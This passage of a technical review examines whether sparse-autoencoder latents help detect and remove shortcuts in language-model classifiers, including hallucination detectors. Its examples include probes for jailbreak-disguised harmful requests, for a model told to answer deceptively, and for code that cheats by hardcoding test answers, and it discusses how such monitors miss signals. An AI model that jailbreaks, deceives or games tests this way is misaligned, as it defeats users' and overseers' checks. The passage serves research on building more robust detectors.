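The punctuation latent helped in the more modest way hoped for, by exposing a fault in the data set. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a fault in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels, and many of those labels were wrong. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 random sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the CoLA label in 25% of cases.

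Kantamneni and colleagues found both faults with a simpler method that did not use an SAE. For the texts by people and ChatGPT, they applied the dense logistic regression to each of about 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest scores, most of which were punctuation. For CoLA, they looked at sentences labelled as grammatical that the dense probe confidently classified as ungrammatical, and again found many mistakes in the labels.

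Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead researchers, discuss this comparison in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They found latents much easier to use in practice because sites like Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and passages. They expect the simpler method to fail when the shortcut is only the second or third most relevant latent, because a dense probe gives each token one score and the strongest pattern could fill the whole list.

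The bioweapons study offers some support for this argument, because reading the dense probe's largest weights revealed polite closings but missed the formatting requests. The support is limited because Bricken and colleagues looked at individual activation entries, while Kantamneni and colleagues use a simpler and probably better method that scores tokens with the whole probe. In a hallucination detector, numbers could easily be a pattern like the formatting requests, secondary to the task or the length of the answer.

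A classifier's errors can also point to a shortcut. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a tool that ranks latents by how a classifier performs on the texts where each latent fires. In the invented example, ranking by overall error rate would miss the number latent, because the detector is wrong on 20% of training answers and 50% of company histories whether or not they contain a number. But the tool can also rank latents by a particular kind of mistake, such as flagging supported answers. Among answers with numbers, the share that are supported but wrongly flagged rises from 20% in training to 50% in the company histories, while it is zero among answers without numbers. This check needs labelled answers from the new source, and the paper doesn't test it on shifted data.

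### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to recognise requests with harmful intent, including those worded to get around a model's refusals (jailbreaks). The training set had 4,046 prompts, with the harmful ones taken from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

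The 3,850 shifted prompts came from different collections than the training prompts. Some training prompts hid a harmful request in a role-play, while others quoted harmful text but only asked how many words it contained. The shifted set used different jailbreaks, and its harmless prompts asked for things like synonyms for the key words of a harmful text. A probe that had only learned to detect dangerous vocabulary would do badly on these prompts.

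The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted prompts. No single latent fit even the training set. Using five latents closed most of the gap with the dense probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. On the shifted prompts, however, the probes on latents did distinctly worse than the dense probe. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

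Part of the reason is that the SAE discards information. Smith and colleagues removed the limit on the number of latents by training a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on test data from the training source, but by 0.048 on the shifted prompts. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that a classifier trained on the part of the activations their SAE failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the latents.

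Losses of this kind would matter for number latents if the SAE discarded information about how a number relates to its source. The SAE would then still represent that a year occurs in the text, but not that the documents contain that year. One might expect this if common patterns get latents before rare ones. Neither study tested whether this happens.

Smith and colleagues list several other possible reasons for the failure, including that an SAE may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the intended concept. Training a sparse probe then doesn't favor the right latents, as in the invented example. Using fewer latents can even make the failure worse if the shortcut is the strongest latent.

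The dense probe's near-perfect result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe benefited from a clean-up of the data that the latents had made possible. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. One of the latents that best separated the two groups appeared to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before they ran the comparison, and they acknowledge that the dense probe would presumably have learned these shortcuts otherwise. The study shows that dense probes can generalise well from clean data, but it does not show that they resist shortcuts.

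*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that dense probes on activations perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both dense probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. When a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a label that a weighted sum of the concepts could predict may not be predictable from a weighted sum of the activations. A correct answer full of dates is a new combination of this kind for a detector whose training data contained dates mainly in invented statements.

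### Where latents did better

Kantamneni and colleagues did find a setting in which latents looked promising. When they max-pooled the latents over the whole text, the share of tasks on which latents beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But a pooled probe has access to every token, while those baselines see only one. They therefore gave the dense probe a way to combine tokens too:

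$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{t'} e^{x_{t'} \cdot q}}$$

The probe uses a learned vector $q$ to set the weight $a_t$ of each token $t$, and a vector $v$ to turn the token's activation $x_t$ into a score. When the baselines included this probe, classifiers built on latents outperformed them on only 8.7% of tasks.

Differences in baseline also help explain why published results disagree. Gallifant and colleagues found that pooled latents beat a dense probe on the last token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that this result need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues' findings, since the studies differ in the baseline, the selection of latents and several other respects. Kantamneni and colleagues' pooled comparisons did not use shifted data, so they are of limited help in judging pooled detectors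 like RAGLens.

Dugan and colleagues report the strongest recent result for latents on shifted data. They trained their detectors of machine-written text on 610,000 documents from a collection covering 41 language models. The table gives the AUC on documents from the same source and on three shifted sets, two from the same competition and one from the RAID benchmark.

| AUC | Same source | Shifted set 1 | Shifted set 2 | RAID |
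|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned as a detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Latents of the original Gemma-2-2B | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | 0.995 | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.917 |

The classifier built on the original model's latents does worse than the fine-tuned detector on text like the training set and better on all three shifted sets. But the SAE doesn't seem to explain this advantage, since the fine-tuned model's latents generalise as poorly as the fine-tuned model itself (last row). Fine-tuning may have adapted the activations too closely to the training documents. A dense probe on the original model might have done just as well as the latents, but the comparison doesn't include one.

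Restricting the classifier to well-described latents didn't make it more robust either. For the original model, the filter lowered the AUC on the second shifted set from 0.942 to 0.882. Some poorly described latents were evidently still useful on the shifted data, so a poor description doesn't prove that a latent is a shortcut. Dugan and colleagues don't report separate results for number latents.

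### Tracing a stock phrase to its source

Latents can also reveal accidental correlations before anyone trains a classifier. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 65,536 latents fired on each. They then looked for pairs of latents that often fire on the same texts although their descriptions have little in common. This excludes obvious pairs, such as "dog" and "pet". The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

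$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts on which latent $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share on which $i$ and $j$ both fire. The value is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only fire together.

The method was applied to 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model. It linked latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts to latents for "hope" in the responses. Reading the examples showed that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which explained the link. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this one.

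The correlation in the training data did not show that Tulu-3 had learned the pattern, so Jiang and colleagues then tested the model on new prompts. These varied in five respects, including whether the problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. Problems with both several parts and a character triggered the phrase, sometimes even when they were about programming rather than mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used for comparison, never produced it.

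The method could be useful for number latents, but a high cut-off might miss them. In the invented training set, numbers and unsupported answers each occur in half of all cases, and they occur together in 40%. Treating the label as another latent gives an NPMI of 0.51. Jiang and colleagues examined pairs above 0.6 on two other data sets, and that cut-off would exclude this shortcut even though it gives a detector 80% accuracy.

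However, an analyst can find out which other properties of the texts a number latent occurs with without using labels. On RAGTruth, the analyst could pair the latents that fire on the prompts with those that fire on the answers. If the latent for opening hours fired mainly on answers to prompts with Yelp records, the pair should be easy to spot. This would link the latent to the task, but finding out whether the detector relies on it would still require changing the answers and checking whether the score changes.

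## Tests that ablate or amplify latents

An analyst can test a detector by adding a dated sentence to an answer, or by changing the latent itself, either ablating it (setting it to zero) or amplifying it. Changing the value that the classifier receives shows whether the classifier relies on the latent. To test whether the language model uses the latent to produce its output, the analyst can change the activation inside the model and let the model continue from there.

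In a logistic regression on pooled latents, setting latent $k$ to zero lowers the log-odds by $w_k\bar{z}_k$, so the analyst does not have to run the language model again. A dense probe doesn't receive latents, so the analyst has to subtract the latent's contribution from the activation:

$$x' = x - z_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the latent's decoder direction. If the probe has weights $w$, its score changes by $-z_k(w\cdot d_k)$. Passing $x'$ to the remaining layers of the language model instead of to the probe answers the second question.

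RAGLens classifies answers that already exist, so it could rely on a number latent that the model doesn't use when writing. Xiong and colleagues changed what the model wrote by intervening on latent 22790, but that can't show how much the detector relies on that latent.

Ablating or amplifying a latent cannot by itself identify a shortcut. In the invented training set, a detector with only one latent becomes useless when that latent is ablated, whether the latent fires on all numbers or mostly on unsupported ones. Tests on other data can show the difference. For example, removing the academic-formatting latent hurt Bricken and colleagues' classifier on some synthetic prompts but not on prompts written by people.

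### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Spurious correlation removal is a standard procedure for this comparison. It derives from SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting gender.

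"Sparse Feature Circuits" trained a linear classifier to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M and traced its accuracy to 67 latents. After reading passages on which each latent fires, the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero and tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They then optionally retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the 55 latents still set to zero.

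| Accuracy on the balanced set | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier ignores gender. Ablating latents removed most of the bias without using labels that separate gender from profession. Ablating neurons instead failed because almost none of them were interpretable.

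Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the method into an automatic benchmark for SAEs:

1. Train a probe for profession on the biased set.
2. Rank the latents by how strongly they are tied to gender.
3. Set the top latents to zero without retraining the probe.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the balanced set, and compare it with a probe trained directly on profession.

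For the ranking, they train a second probe to detect gender and give each latent the score

$$I_k = (w \cdot d_k)\,(\bar{a}_k^{+} - \bar{a}_k^{-})$$

where $w$ holds the gender probe's weights and $\bar{a}_k^{+}$ and $\bar{a}_k^{-}$ are the latent's average values on texts with and without the attribute. A latent scores high only if it fires at different strengths in the two groups and the probe responds to its direction. In an alternative version closer to SHIFT, they rank latents by their effect on the biased probe, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides which are irrelevant to profession.

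The result is the share of the gap that ablation closes:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

With SHIFT's figures before retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task on three language models, using a different method to select latents. Its profession accuracies were comparable to SHIFT's, and gender accuracy stayed near 50%.

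### Deleting the words instead

The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too simple to validate the method. It describes a probe trained on the output of the model's embedding layer, where each token's activation does not yet depend on the other tokens. When trained on the biased biographies with gendered words removed, the probe was 92.7% accurate on the unbiased set, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data. Someone who knows about the gender shortcut can therefore remove it without an SAE.

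Marks accepts that this makes the task easier than expected, and he is less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. But he argues that SHIFT still has its main advantage, which is that it can remove a known shortcut without labelled data that separate the shortcut from the intended signal. Another participant in the discussion doubts that people will often lack such data, since the effort that goes into interpretability could go into collecting them instead.

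That advantage matters less for dates, because a text search finds most of them and data sets such as RAGTruth should already contain supported answers with dates. Deletion is also a worse remedy for dates than for gender. A biography without "she" still shows the person's profession, but deleting 1987 from an answer removes the claim that the detector should check.

In the invented example, one detector has both the plain number latent and the latent for unsupported numbers. If the analyst deletes all numbers from the company histories, neither latent fires, and the detector's accuracy is 50%. If the analyst keeps the numbers and ablates only the plain latent, accuracy is 70%. Dates would therefore be a harder and more useful test for SHIFT than gender, because ablation could in principle keep a useful signal that deletion removes.

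### How reliable the benchmark is

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends against using spurious correlation removal to compare SAEs. On a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 latents, ablating the top 10 closed 17% of the gap on average, and ablating either 50 or 500 closed 35%. Results varied enough between random seeds that the scores of two SAEs tested once each need to differ by about 0.03 with 10 latents, and 0.09 with 500, before the difference means much.

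Chanin also found problems that, unlike noise, could not be fixed by averaging over more runs. With 10 latents, the usual setting, scores fell during training for two of four SAEs. He also built synthetic activations from known features so that he could construct a perfect SAE. The benchmark ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more latents, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score lower.

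The benchmark does measure something, because scores dropped to about zero when Chanin shuffled the decoder directions or replaced the SAE's weights with random ones. His criticism is about ranking SAEs, which a team repairing one classifier doesn't need to do. It matters more to that team that ablation closed only about a third of the gap. SHIFT's 86% came from a much smaller model, and people chose the latents from many parts of it.

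### What a version for dates would require

Karvonen and colleagues used only the biographies and a set of Amazon reviews labeled by product category and rating. A version for dates would need answers labeled for support and for whether they contain a date. The biased training set would consist of unsupported answers with dates and supported answers without them, and the test set would have equal numbers of all four combinations. All answers should come from one task and have similar lengths.

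The test set would also need to record where each error is. An answer with a correct date and an invented founder belongs to the same group as one with an invented date, but only the second requires the detector to judge the date. RAGTruth's marked passages would allow the two cases to be reported separately.

Choosing which latents to ablate is harder for numbers than for gender. Both latents in the invented example fire only on answers with numbers, so ranking latents by their association with numbers would put both near the top. Ablating both leaves the detector at 50% accuracy on the company histories, which gives a benchmark score of 0. Ablating only the plain latent gives 70%, the highest accuracy these two latents allow on this set, and a score of 1.

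One solution is to rank latents using only supported answers. The plain latent then fires on all the answers with numbers, and the other latent fires on 10% of them. The experiment should also compare the results with those from masking every date in the text and from ablating random latents that fire about as often as the selected ones.

### The part of the activation that latents do not cover

Dense probes have a further problem because they also read the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses ablation to separate what a probe reads from what the language model uses. The main experiment concerns a probe that recognises true statements from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and judged each statement "True" or "False".

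One study ranked latents by how closely their decoder directions align with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 50 latents in the two rankings had only 7 in common. The study then ablated sets of 16 latents.

| Latents ablated | Model's answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
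| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents most aligned with the probe changed its score more but the model's answers less. A set chosen by both alignment and activation had the largest effect on both measures, flipping 17.6% of answers and shifting the score by 0.40. The same caution applies to a classifier's weights, because a number latent with a modest weight and high values can affect the score more than one with a larger weight that barely fires.

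Tiwari and colleagues took their second probe from another study. It reads the activations of Qwen3-8B and detects code that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. When they ablated 50 latents selected for their contribution to the probe's score, 32.7% of the probe's predictions flipped if it read the SAE's reconstruction, compared with only 2.1% if it read the raw activations.

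The reason is that an activation is the sum of the reconstruction and an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$, so the probe's score also has two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

Ablating latents changes only the part of the margin that comes from the reconstruction. For this probe, the average margin was 3.84, of which 1.00 came from the reconstruction and 2.84 from the reconstruction error. Even a perfect choice of latents could therefore affect only about a quarter of the margin.

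This limits how much ablation can repair a dense probe. If the SAE's error also indicates that an answer contains a year, the probe can keep using that information after someone ablates every year latent. A team that checks only the reconstruction would wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone. The benchmark would not detect the remaining shortcut either, because Karvonen and colleagues apply their probes to the SAE's output. One could also deploy the probe on the reconstruction, but Smith and colleagues found that this lowered AUC on shifted prompts.

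The result comes from one probe and one SAE, and it doesn't concern numbers. The share of the probe's margin that comes from the SAE's reconstruction error probably varies a lot, but it is easy to measure before attempting a repair. Detectors like RAGLens avoid this problem because their only inputs are latents. But other latents may still carry the same information. A latent for the year 2020 or for names of months would remain after a general year latent was ablated, and retraining on the same biased data could give those latents more weight.

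### Errors on multiple-choice questions

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined whether latents that predict a model's mistakes also influence its answers. They tested two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, presenting each question in three prompt formats and several answer orders. Classifiers built on latents at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.715.

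Many of these latents might have responded to the format instead of anything related to the error, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave every latent four scores. These measure how much its value depends on the letter of the correct option, the prompt format, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. For the first two they use the share of variance that a grouping explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{A}_c - \bar{A})^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar{A})^2}$$

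Here $A_i$ is the latent's value on prompt $i$, $\bar{A}_c$ is its average over the $n_c$ prompts in group $c$, and $\bar{A}$ is the overall average. For the option letter, they first subtract the latent's average over prompts with the same question and format, so any remaining link between its value and the letter can't come from the question.

They converted each score to a percentile and excluded a latent if any of the four was above the 80th. The remaining latents also had to

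- fire on less than 95% of prompts in every setting;
- fire on at least 100 prompts in at least one setting;
- help predict the outcome in at least two data sets;
- point in a reasonably consistent direction across settings.

Of 81,304 latents that had some predictive value, 2,205 passed. A final selection based on direct effect on the answer left 55, of which 26 were still tagged as possibly linked to format or topic.

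They also adapted HalluSAE, the detector with the two latents for wrong numbers, to these questions. Of the 711 latents its classifier used, 95.5% failed the format and topic filter in every setting where the classifier selected them. The filter excludes the top fifth of latents on each of four scores, which is at most 80% of the latents in a setting, so HalluSAE's selection favours latents tied to format or topic. The classifier had an AUC of 0.775, but classifiers built on random active latents reached 0.761, so good prediction is weak evidence that any particular latent corresponds to the source of an error.

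Nourbakhsh and colleagues set each of the 55 latents to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They tested each latent on up to ten prompts per setting, choosing the prompts where it fired most strongly. As controls, they did the same with randomly chosen latents that were active on the test questions.

In 41,280 interventions on the text of the question or the options, changing the selected latents corrected a wrong answer 35 times and made a right answer wrong 36 times. It corrected 0.19% of initially wrong cases, compared with 0.06% for random latents. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small to be useful for correcting errors. At the last token of the prompt, changing the selected latents shifted the model's preferences less than changing random ones did.

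The audit doesn't report results for number latents, but its filters would be easy to adapt. A fifth score could measure how much a latent's value depends on whether an answer contains a number, separately for supported and unsupported answers. This score should guide inspection rather than exclude latents automatically, because a latent that responds to unsupported numbers would also depend on whether the answer contains a number.

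### One latent in a 27-billion-parameter model

A random control can show that an intervention has an effect, but the effect may not be the intended one. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino used Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model, to repeat an earlier experiment on latents that indicate whether a model knows the person or thing in a question. The best single latent distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a dense probe.

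Vicentino calls these results statistically indistinguishable. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.731–0.898 for the latent and 0.823–0.941 for the probe, so the comparison could easily have missed a real gap of several points.

Steering that latent had no effect on whether the model refused appropriately. Ablating 200 latents at once had an effect between 4 and 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets. This ablation made the model invent more, though it looked like a success until Claude judged the answers. On questions about known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

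The same mistake is possible with number latents. If amplifying one reduces the number of dates a model invents, it may also reduce the number the model gets right, and counting only the invented dates would hide that loss.

### The cost when numbers are real evidence

Ablation can sometimes remove an unwanted use of information and leave a legitimate one intact. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated latents in Gemma-2-9B that contributed to stereotypes about race, gender and professions. This reduced stereotyping while preserving the model's accuracy at recognising demographic groups from names. But stereotyping and recognition are separate tasks with separate outputs, whereas a hallucination detector combines legitimate and unwanted uses of numbers in a single score.

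In the invented example, ablating the plain number latent in the detector with both latents has these effects:

| Detector with both latents | Accuracy | Unsupported answers flagged | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, before ablation | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Training set, after ablation | 73% | 48% | 2% |
| Company histories, before ablation | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Company histories, after ablation | 70% | 48% | 8% |

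Ablation makes the detector more accurate on the company histories and less accurate on answers like those in training, where answers with numbers are more likely to contain inventions. On a mixture of the two kinds, the ablated detector is more accurate unless at least 74% of the answers resemble the training set. Accuracy counts missed inventions and false alarms equally, but someone who mainly wants to avoid missing inventions might not accept a drop from 80% to 48% in the share of unsupported answers caught.

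Some of that drop depends on the value the analyst sets the latent to. Setting a pooled number latent to zero biases the detector toward treating answers as supported, because it has learned that an answer without numbers probably is. Fixing the latent at the value it takes when a number is present would instead make the detector flag every answer. Either constant removes the latent's influence on how the detector ranks answers, so the analyst should choose a new threshold after the ablation.

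Ablation does more harm if one latent carries both signals. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 on ordinary numbers and 2 on those that would have fired the separate latent for unsupported numbers. Setting it to zero removes the real evidence along with the shortcut, and accuracy on the company histories stays at 50%. In an additive model like the one in RAGLens, each latent has its own curve, so the analyst could instead flatten the curve so that 0 and 1 contribute equally and only 2 raises the risk. This would give 70% on the company histories. To choose that cut-off for a real latent, the analyst would need to measure how strongly it fires on numbers that the documents support.
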